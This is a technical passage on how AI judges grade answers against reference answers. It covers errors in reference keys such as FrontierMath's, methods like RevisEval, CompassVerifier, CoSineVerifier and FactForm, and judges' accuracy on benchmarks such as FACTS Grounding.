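One of the questions asks for the area of a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose a suitable formula:

$$\text{Area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert x_1(y_2 - y_3) + x_2(y_3 - y_1) + x_3(y_1 - y_2)\rvert$$

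With these vertices, the three terms are 0 × (1 − 3) = 0, −1 × (3 − 0) = −3 and 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the middle term as +3, which made the sum zero, and answered that the three points lie on a straight line. A sketch shows that they don't. The sides from the origin to the other two vertices meet at a right angle and have lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is again ½ × √2 × 3√2 = 3.

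Expert review doesn't remove every error either. One of the finance references that Krumdick and colleagues print in full divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gives 33.24% instead of 33.26%, an error anyone could have caught with a calculator. The first answer in the same conversation uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99, although the question gives $550,750,000. Neither error changes the result when it is rounded to the nearest percent, and the reference also gives that rounded figure. But a strict judge could still reject a candidate that did the division correctly.

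Errors are a worse problem in benchmarks with much harder questions. FrontierMath contains several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had expert mathematicians review every problem. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a new AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to the notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI considered most of the flags probably valid and planned a thorough human review.

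The final count was higher still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's 42% figure combines wrong answers and faulty questions, and Epoch doesn't give the share of each. The figure is about eight times the earlier estimate, which was probably low because few reviewers will spend days solving a problem from scratch, and someone who reads through a plausible solution can miss the same step that its author missed. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.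 We would expect higher scores if the old version had been rejecting correct answers.

FrontierMath scores answers automatically, without an LLM judge. The candidate submits a short program that returns its answer. A more capable or stricter grader can't fix a wrong reference answer or a faulty software test.

### Questions with many good answers

The triangle has one area, but a request for a story or for advice has many good answers. A common objection to references is that they penalise good answers to such requests for being different. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday requests with human preferences between two answers. The prompt asks which word group "Happy, Joyful" belongs to. One candidate answered "Happy -> Emotions" and the other, which people preferred, answered "Emotions". GPT-4's own reference answer put the words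 in the group of synonyms, which was defensible but had little bearing on which candidate was better. When GPT-4 judged the candidates with that reference, it complained that neither had mentioned synonyms and picked the first one.

Larger comparisons also support the objection. Zhang and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, to compare references with the answers under review. They then divided the judge's agreement with people when it had a reference by its agreement when it had none. A ratio above 1 means the reference helped. GPT-4 generated the references for MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, and people wrote the others.

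| Task | Similarity of reference to answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 1.20 |
| Putting data into words | 59 | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench | 25 | 1.00 |
| Summaries | 24 | 1.02 |
| AlpacaFarm | 13 | 0.95 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.74 |

The table covers only six tasks and shows no clear trend in the middle, but the results at its ends are clear enough. A reference helped with translation, where good answers resemble each other. References written by people made GPT-4's ratings of story endings worse, and good endings can be quite unlike one another. For a smaller judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with human ratings of stories fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

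### Revising the answer into a reference

RevisEval, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in reply, builds a new reference for each answer. A model first revises the candidate's answer to make it better, and the judge then compares the original with the revised version. If $x$ is the instruction, $a$ the grading criterion and $y$ the answer, the reviser $R$ writes the reference

$$r^* = R(y \mid x, a)$$

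and the judge $F$ gives the score

$$s = F(y \mid x, a, r^*).$$

The reviser has little to change in an answer that is already good, so the two texts differ more when the reviser has to correct a mistake. One candidate converted 15 °C to 77 °F, and the revised version gave 59 °F. Another sorted a list of fruit but dropped the duplicates, and the revision restored them. For "Happy, Joyful", the revised reference was just "Emotions", and the judge picked the answer that people preferred.

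Pairwise grading needs one reference for two answers. The method picks one answer at random to revise into the reference and shows the reviser the other as guidance, with a warning that it may contain errors. Zhang and colleagues also tried merging the answers, which produced incoherent text, and revising each separately, which favoured whichever answer the reference came from.

The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with people. The Llama judge is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers fine-tuned for grading.

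| Judge | Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4 | Revised by GPT-4 | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama | None | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama | Llama's own answer | 74.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama | Revised by Llama | 75.2% | 64.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama | GPT-4's own answer | 78.0% | 65.5% | 63.0% |
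| Llama | Revised by GPT-4 | 79.3% | 67.1% | 64.9% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, revision beat an ordinary self-generated reference by about five points on AlpacaFarm, where good answers vary most, but did slightly worse on LLMBar, where the instructions are precise. The extra computation doesn't explain the gains over having no reference, because a majority vote of three GPT-4 runs without a reference still scored below RevisEval on all three sets. For the small Llama judge, a better writer mattered more than revision, as GPT-4's unrevised answers helped it more on every set than Llama's own revisions did.

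RevisEval raised GPT-4o's accuracy at judging correctness on JudgeBench from 50.3% to 64.0%. Most of the gain came from knowledge questions, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 72.7%. Accuracy on coding questions fell from 35.7% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an ordinary self-generated reference on JudgeBench, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from revision and how much from having the model write any answer before it judges.

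Nobody checks the revised reference, so any error that the reviser overlooks stays in it. The method is therefore suited to open-ended questions and to mistakes that a model can spot while trying to improve the text. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge still needs a checked reference.

### What references add for weak and strong judges

Shi and colleagues tested how much one fixed reference per prompt helps judges on instructions without a single right answer. They used 1,385 pairs of answers with human preferences, from five datasets of instructions, conversations and summaries. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open models each compared every pair in both orders.

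The main prompt, RefEval, presents the reference as correct and has the judge check facts against it and assess how closely each answer matches it. With a second prompt, RefMatch, the judge decides only which answer is more similar to the reference. Averaged over the 11 judges, accuracy was 73.7% without a reference, 77.7% with RefMatch and 79.1% with RefEval. An older prompt that simply included the same GPT-4o references reached 74.0%, so most of the benefit depended on telling the judge how to use the reference.

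The weaker judges gained most, as this selection shows:

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o reference, RefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Model-written references helped strong judges little. GPT-4o scored 86.8% without a reference, 87.6% with its own, and 84.6% with RefMatch. To test whether better references would help, an expert edited some of GPT-4o's references for a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer was designed to be appealing. The expert saw only the instruction, not the two answers or the human verdict.

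| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o reference | With human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |

The edits covered only 23 pairs, which Shi and colleagues chose from those GPT-4o had judged wrongly. GPT-4o's score on those pairs could hardly fall, so the similar gain for GPT-4.1 is better evidence, though it amounts to only about six pairs. The study includes no judge newer than GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show whether checked references would still help the frontier judges of 2026 on this kind of task.

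References from much weaker models did little harm. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with references from the 7B model Tulu 2 and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. The judge's task here is to predict which answer people prefer, and a mediocre reference can still illustrate what the instruction asks for. Wrong references did more damage in *No Free Labels* because each had a false final result, and the whole verdict depended on that result.

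### When one reference is too few

Several references can cover more of the good answers than one. Shi and colleagues had each judge grade a pair several times, with a reference from a different model each time, and took the majority verdict. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Prompts that showed the judge three references at once did worse than RefEval with one, so it seems better to run the comparisons separately. For most purposes, a gain of less than one point won't justify producing three references and running the judge three times.

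Stating which parts of the reference matter may help more. RefMatch has the judge identify the essential parts before it compares anything. A person can do this once for each question when writing the reference. For a question about a drug's side effects, the reference might list the three effects that any good answer must mention and leave the order, tone and length open. RefEval, by contrast, counts content beyond the reference against an answer. That suits short factual questions but could penalize a more thorough answer to an open one.

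References do not suit every task. Shi and colleagues also trained two models on verdicts that the models gave with and without references. References brought large improvements in coding and mathematics for both models. On creative tasks, the benefit was considerable for Llama 3 8B but smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B. Together with the results on story endings, this suggests using a rubric when good answers share no particular content, and references only when they do.

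### A checklist for accepting a reference

1. Have someone solve the question without seeing the reference, then compare the results. For a calculation, a program can do this. Reading through the existing solution is not enough.
2. Check the question as well. It should contain everything needed for the answer, and its figures should match those in the reference. If the answer can change over time, add a date.
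3. Recompute every number and make sure that the final answer follows from the working. A correct result with invalid reasoning is a faulty reference if the judge will compare steps.
4. Write down what counts as a match, including units, rounding, other names for the same thing and whether the method matters.
5. If the question allows several good answers, mark the essential content. Then run the judge on two or three good answers that differ from the reference. If it rejects them, change the reference or grade with a rubric.
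6. Record who or what wrote the reference and who checked it. A second call to the model that wrote it is not an independent check.
7. Run several strong candidates on the questions and recheck the reference wherever they agree with each other but not with it. They may share a mistake, so their agreement is a reason to look again and not a reason to change the key.
8. Estimate the error rate of the whole set by solving a random sample again. If 30 references turn out to be correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.
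9. Remove a question if the reviewers can't settle on an answer. After any correction, grade all the candidates again and report which version of the key produced the scores.

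## Comparing an answer with its reference

Once a reference has passed its checks, the grader still has to decide whether the candidate's answer is equivalent to it. For example, if a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads and the reference is "0.5", candidates might correctly answer "1/2", "50%" or "half". The table shows how the common methods handle these answers and gives a case where each method fails.

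| Method | 1/2 | 50% | half | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Every other way of writing the answer |
| Rules for numbers and units | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, unless the rules include number words | Accepts 50% where "0.5" means half a percent |
| Symbolic comparison | Accepts | Depends on the software | Rejects | Accepts 2/4 where the question asks for lowest terms |
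| General judge | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Guesses whether 8,191/16,382 is one half |
| Model trained for matching | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Applies a convention from its training that doesn't suit the question |

Each rule for comparing numbers depends on an assumption about the question. Suppose a price rose by 0.5% and the reference gives this as "0.5". A rule that converts percentages to decimals turns the answer "50%" into 0.5 and accepts it, although it is a hundred times too large. Graders also need a rule for rounding. OpenAI's grading prompt for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is wrong.

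Symbolic software treats both answers as mathematical expressions and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. It first has to find and parse the expression in the response. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that Math-Verify, a tool for checking mathematical answers, can fail to match 2*2 with 4.

A general judge can read "half" without a special rule, and it can tell from the question whether 0.5 is a probability or a percentage. Arithmetic is harder for it. The fraction 8,191/16,382 is exactly one half, but a judge that doesn't do the division could easily mistake 8,191/16,384 for the same value.

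### Testing formulas at random points

Two formulas can be equal without looking alike. Software can check whether they are equal by simplifying their difference, but this can take a long time, and substituting numbers is often quicker. If the reference is (x + 1)² and the candidate wrote x² + 2x + 1, both give 64 at x = 7. A candidate who wrote x² + 1 gets 50, so that answer is wrong. But at x = 0 the reference and the wrong answer both give 1, so the test can pass a wrong formula if it uses a point where the two agree.

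For polynomials, the risk has a simple upper limit. Let $P$ be the reference, $Q$ the candidate's answer and $D = P - Q$ their difference. If $P$ and $Q$ are not the same polynomial, $D$ has some degree $d$ and equals zero for at most $d$ values of $x$. Those are the only values at which $P$ and $Q$ agree. If a program picks $x$ at random from $S$ different values, then

$$\Pr[P(x) = Q(x)] \le \frac{d}{S}.$$

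In the example, $D = 2x$ has degree 1, so a random whole number from 0 to 999 misses the error with probability 1 in 1,000. With a difference of degree 20 and a million values to choose from, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 50,000. A second independent point lowers that limit to 1 in 2.5 billion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the same limit to formulas with several variables, where $d$ is the total degree and the program picks each variable's value independently.

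Comparing polynomials at random points never rejects a correct answer if the program calculates exactly, because equal polynomials agree everywhere. With rounded decimals, the program needs to allow a small tolerance. The limit on how often the test passes a wrong answer doesn't cover other functions. √(x²) and x agree at every positive point but differ at every negative one, so the program should draw points from the whole range that the question allows. The test also ignores form, so it will pass x(x + 2) + 1 even if the question asked for the brackets to be multiplied out.

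### Models trained to match answers

Many answers mix words and formulas in ways that no fixed rule covers. To find answers that are difficult to grade, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses for *CompassVerifier*, from 53 models answering questions from existing benchmarks. Three Qwen2.5 models graded the responses against the references, and the researchers dropped those on which the models agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest using several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into a training set, and people labelled about 5,000 still in dispute.

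After further filtering, 2,817 of the labelled responses became a test called VerifierBench. It contains 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid responses. "Invalid" covers refusals, responses that break off or repeat endlessly, and cases where the question or reference is faulty. Most of the disputed responses were wrong, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that judges lean towards accepting answers.

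The people who labelled the responses also gave their reasons, and the researchers sorted these into more than 30 patterns. Many of them depend on what the question asks for:

| Difference from the reference | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a formula | The formulas are equal and the question sets no form | The question asks for the simplest form and the answer could be simpler |
| Number of answers | The reference lists alternatives and the response gives one | The question asks for all of them and the response gives one |
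| Units | The values agree after conversion | The values still differ after conversion |
| Change of mind | The response corrects its own mistake | The response abandons a correct answer |

CompassVerifier is a family of three models that Liu and colleagues trained on this kind of material. They added equivalent versions of formulas, checked with algebra software, and examples built from the error patterns. Together, these additions raised the 7B model's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%. The table compares the family with general judges. For this test, an invalid response counts as incorrect.

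| Judge | Accuracy, average of four fields | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, formulas | F1, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 53.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 63.9% | 67.2% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 69.4% | 69.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 22.9% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 85.0% | 76.3% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 87.5% | 79.4% | 71.1% | 61.2% |
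| CompassVerifier 32B | 90.8% | 84.1% | 79.9% | 71.4% |

The GPT models' low F1 on formulas suggests that they rejected most of the correct formula answers. Their accuracy does not show this because most of the formula answers were wrong.

These figures understate how well general judges match ordinary answers, since VerifierBench contains only disputed cases. The comparison also favours CompassVerifier because its training data came from the same collection as the test and every judge had to give its verdict without reasoning first. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a separate benchmark, CompassVerifier 32B still beat DeepSeek-V3 by 89.7% to 81.8%. Two older trained matchers couldn't follow VerifyBench's prompt, so a developer should use a trained matcher with the prompt it was built for. Trained matchers can also accept responses that contain no answer.

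Matching errors hurt training when the grades serve as rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with different graders and tested it on AIME 2024, a school competition. The model scored 2.7% before training, 8.9% after training with Math-Verify as the grader, 19.6% with the general model Qwen2.5 32B and 21.2% with CompassVerifier 7B. Switching from Math-Verify to a general language model accounted for most of the improvement.

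### Matching with a calculator

In science questions, a matcher often has to calculate before it can compare. For example, a reference may give the energy of a photon as hc/λ with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, while the candidate writes 3.97 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The matcher has to insert the values of h and c, convert the wavelength to metres and divide.

CoSineVerifier, which Feng and colleagues built for such cases, is a 4-billion-parameter model with two tools, a Python interpreter and a unit converter. It reads the question, the reference and the response, then decides whether to use a tool. If so, it writes a short program, which runs in a sandbox, and bases its verdict on the output.

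For the training data, three models each graded 1.14 million responses three times. The researchers kept about 63,000 responses on which the nine verdicts differed. When they sorted these by type of error, wrong calculations were the largest group at 25%. Another 6% came from a defective question or reference, which a better matcher can't fix.

The model first learned from 29,339 successful examples of tool use and then through reinforcement learning. It received 1 point for a correct verdict, or 1.5 if it had used a tool. For a wrong verdict, it received no points if it had used a tool and lost half a point if it had not. During reinforcement learning, accuracy on the cases where the model used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0%. Training without the first stage failed because the model made faulty tool calls and got stuck repeating them.

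| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, hard part | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 96.0% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| o3, with reasoning | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier 32B, no reasoning | 96.3% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| CoSineVerifier 4B, no reasoning or tools | 95.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| CoSineVerifier 4B, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |

All five do about equally well on the ordinary part of VerifyBench, so the choice of judge matters mainly for difficult answers. On the 1,000 hard answers, the small model with tools judges about 32 more correctly than o3. It is unclear how much the tools contribute to this lead, because the version without them also skips reasoning and starts from a different base model. When o3 is allowed to reason, it does as well on the hard part as CompassVerifier 32B. The large lead of trained matchers on VerifierBench may therefore be due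 in good part to the ban on reasoning. Neither study tested a 2026 frontier model as a judge.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

The methods so far assume that a judge will use the reference it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this assumption by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "random swap" replaces him with a name from another question, Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. A "plausible swap" uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, here the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

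GPT-4o then wrote one answer to agree with each reference. This gives four combinations to grade, and a judge that follows the reference should mark them like this:

| | Answer names Buffon | Answer names Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is Buffon | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference is Lehmann | Incorrect | Correct |

When a fact has changed since the judge's training, a correct reference can conflict with the judge's memory. The swap creates the same conflict in a controlled way, which is why the judge should accept a false answer here.

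Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families used the SimpleQA prompt to grade answers to questions from four datasets. The researchers checked the swapped references by hand and used only those that conflicted with what the judge believed. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six of the judges lost when the reference was swapped. SciQ contains science questions, and most PopQA questions ask who did something.

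| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o mainly rejected answers that agreed with the swapped reference, accepting only 14% of them on SciQ with random swaps. Llama 3.3 70B made that mistake too, and also accepted 58% of the answers that were true but contradicted the reference.

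Further results suggest that the judge's own beliefs cause the loss. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the loss nearly vanished, so the judges could do the comparison when the reference matched their beliefs. The loss was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one. It was small for questions about fast-changing facts, on which a judge probably has weaker beliefs.

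The paper concludes that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. That holds for size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. But the table suggests that training a model to reason can help a lot. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Such training isn't always enough, as the thinking version of Qwen3 4B still lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps.

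The researchers also tried to fix GPT-4o with better prompts. These are its losses in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to use only the reference, not outside knowledge | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

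The direct instruction is worth including, though it removes only a third of the loss for random swaps and very little for plausible ones. Reasoning improved results on plausible swaps but made them slightly worse on average for random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o gave the right verdict without reasoning and the wrong one with it. In all 50, it used the reasoning to overrule the reference. For example, one swapped reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected an answer that agreed with it because the enemy should be Shere Khan.

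### Why judges follow some wrong references

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues' judges readily followed subtly wrong references, which seems to be the opposite result. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different kinds of wrong reference. A subtly wrong reference resembles a plausible swap, and most judges followed plausible swaps most of the time. Krumdick and colleagues' judges seem to have largely ignored random references, as many judges did with random swaps. The studies also score the same behaviour differently, since a judge that follows a false reference passes the swap test but fails the one in *No Free Labels*.

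The type of question may explain some of the remaining difference. A judge can recall who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has to redo the calculation to reject a wrong figure in the telephone lease. The results on famous names and fast-changing facts fit this explanation, but it is a guess, since neither study gave the same judges both kinds of question. A direct test would be to put plausible errors into the references for both well-known facts and long calculations, and compare how often each judge rejects them.

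The more faithfully a judge follows its references, as GPT-5 does, the more important it is for developers to check them. GPT-4o's tendency to disregard references gives some protection against absurd ones, but it lowers accuracy whenever the reference is right and the judge's own knowledge is out of date.

### References that leave out correct answers

A true reference can still cause grading errors because it doesn't cover every correct answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people grade 141 short answers from two models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained the reference reduced the false rejections to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers.

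Some of the rejected answers were only paraphrases. For others, the reference list was incomplete or partly wrong, and a judge given only the references can't correct for that. On 624 development answers, such a judge was too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

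These errors can also mislead decisions other than which model is best. The researchers used the grades to choose between ways of turning a model's stated confidence into a probability. Grading by exact match led them to choose methods that lowered the confidence, because it had marked so many correct answers wrong. A rule that accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence accepted 57 fewer correct answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 answers with these methods than with the model's raw confidence. On a fresh set of questions, the effect was smaller and uncertain.

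Their remedy, FactForm, accepts a match with the reference and looks for further evidence only when there is none. Before grading, a language model writes a short note on the facts using passages from Wikipedia. It sees the question but not the candidate's answer, so the answer can't influence the search. The judge then fills in a form:

1. Does the response commit to one answer, to several or to none?
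2. Is that answer equivalent to a reference, more specific, less specific, only part of what the question asks for, or different?
3. If it doesn't match, does the note support it, contradict it or leave the matter open?
4. If the answer is different and the note leaves the matter open, does the judge's own knowledge settle it?
5. Does the response contain a false statement about the very thing the question asks?

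A program turns the form into a score. An answer scores 1 if it matches the reference or the note supports it, and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note neither supports nor contradicts the answer, a less specific answer scores 0.85, a different one that the judge believes to be correct scores 0.75, and a partial one scores 0.6. A false statement about the thing asked reduces the score to a quarter of its value. The final score is a weighted average of the form's score (90%) and the judge's own estimate of the probability that the answer is right (10%).

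For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the references give Cleveland, which is out of date. The note supports the answer "Columbus", so FactForm accepts it. Another question is where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference is the suburb of Moonee Ponds, and the candidate's answer, "Melbourne", is less specific, but the note supports it as well.

Feng, Zhang and Chen then tested FactForm on 998 new answers, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. People labelled 400 of these by looking up the facts without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset had labelled incorrect were factually correct. Because scores can lie between 0 and 1, the table gives the average score of wrong answers and the average amount by which correct answers fell short of 1. The balanced error is the mean of the two.

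| Grader | Given to wrong answers | Lost by correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Answer contains the reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| Judge with references only, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm accepts many more correct answers, but it also gives more credit to wrong ones. Someone mainly worried about accepting wrong answers, for example because the grades will train a model, may prefer the judge with references only. That judge was also more accurate on answers that the dataset marked correct, with a balanced error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244. A loosely worded note can also mislead FactForm. When the question was which number on the Beaufort scale is a gale, the reference was 8, but the note mentioned forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted "9".

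The result also depends on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 answers that every grader scored, compared with about 0.05 for the judges with references only, a difference within the margin of error. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as a judge with references only. It makes most sense when the references are old or incomplete. If they are current and complete, a plain comparison is cheaper and probably at least as accurate.

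### A prompt and an order of work

The prompt below tells the judge to describe how the answer relates to the reference, and a program then assigns the grade. The prompt includes the direct instruction that reduced GPT-4o's losses.

```
Compare a response with the reference answers to a question.
Use only the references. They may differ from what you believe.
Do not solve the question yourself.
```

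Question: {question}
Reference answers (matching any one is enough): {references}
What counts as a match: {units, rounding, required form}
Response: {response}

1. Copy the final answer from the response.
   If there is none, write "none". If it offers several
   without choosing, write "several".
2. If there is one final answer, choose a label:
   same           same meaning or value as a reference
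   more specific  more precise and consistent with a reference
   less specific  consistent with a reference but less precise
   partial        only some of the items the question asks for
   different      none of the above
3. If you think the references are wrong, add "check reference".
   Do not change the label.
```

The last instruction lets the judge report a disagreement without acting on it. This may make judges follow the reference more closely, but that is untested. A developer can check by swapping the references for 20 or 30 questions and seeing whether the labels change as they should. If a question needs every item in the reference, the developer has to change the instruction that one match is enough.

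The methods work best when run in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least. The early steps should serve mainly to accept answers rather than reject them, because a failed text comparison is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

1. Check that the response contains a final answer. A program can catch empty, broken-off and endlessly repeating responses before a model has a chance to accept them.
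2. Try an exact match against every accepted form of the answer. A mismatch is final only if the question dictates the form, as with the letter of a multiple-choice option.
3. Apply the question's own rules for numbers, units and rounding.
4. For formulas, use symbolic comparison or random points. If the question asks for a particular form, check that separately.
5. Give the remaining answers to a judge or a trained matcher. If the comparison needs arithmetic, use one that can run code.
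6. Treat "less specific", "partial" and "different" as provisional if the references may be incomplete. Look up the facts or ask a person, and add any correct answer that turns up to the reference list.
7. Have people check a sample of acceptances and rejections from each step. A faulty rule in step 3 makes the same mistake every time, so even a small sample can reveal it.

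## Checking factual claims against documents and search results

Nobody writes a reference answer for every biography, contract summary or medical report a model might produce. These outputs can contain dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong. A judge can still grade them if it has evidence to check them against. Sometimes the evidence is a document in the prompt, such as the contract the candidate had to summarise. If the candidate wrote from memory, the judge has to search for evidence.

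In both cases, the developer must decide whether the judge should check for support or for truth. Suppose a museum's leaflet from 2019 gives the admission price as $12, but the museum now charges $15. A judge that checks for support from the leaflet should accept the claim "admission costs $12" and reject "admission costs $15", while a judge that checks for truth should do the opposite. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines its score by support from a source that users trust, not by truth.

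### Checking against a document in the prompt

FACTS Grounding is a benchmark for answers that must rely on a supplied document. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The documents average 2,500 tokens (word fragments) and can reach 32,000. One prompt asks for a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complications in a French hospital's study of pregnancies in women aged 40 or over. The benchmark excludes requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so checking these answers is probably easier than checking many real financial or legal reports.

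Each judge sees the document, the request and the candidate's response, and marks the response accurate only if the document supports every statement that needs support. A candidate could pass this test by writing almost nothing. Asked to explain why a company's revenue fell, for example, it could reply only that the company faced challenges. The judges therefore also check whether the response meets the request, and the benchmark counts the response as inaccurate if it doesn't.

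Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts with each of three judges on about 400 human-labelled responses. The table shows the error rates for three of them. With the whole-response prompt, the judge reasons step by step and then gives one verdict. With the sentence prompt, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, and copies out the excerpt that supports or contradicts it. The third prompt adds a second check to the sentence prompt.

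| Judge | Error | Whole response | By sentence | By sentence, with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | False acceptance | 94% | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | False rejection | 1% | 17% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | False acceptance | 95% | 56% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | False rejection | 4% | 5% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | False acceptance | 73% | 34% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | False rejection | 7% | 35% | 49% |

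GPT-4o accepted 94% of the responses with unsupported statements when it gave a single verdict on each response, even though it had the document in its prompt. When it checked each sentence separately, it accepted 32% of those responses, but it also rejected many more of the fully supported ones. Only about 13% of the labelled responses had unsupported statements, so these false acceptance rates are rough estimates.

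*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark in December 2025. It kept the candidates' prompts, made small changes to the judge's prompt and switched to two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge accepts some share of a candidate's responses, and the candidate's score is the average of the two shares. Using judges from two companies limits self-preference. In the first edition, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data science platform Kaggle tests the candidates and owns the private half of the prompts.

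The researchers compared the new judges with human labels on 320 responses. The accuracy, precision and recall they report imply the following error rates and kappas:

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9% | 51% | 17% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 32% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Accepts every response | 78.8% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

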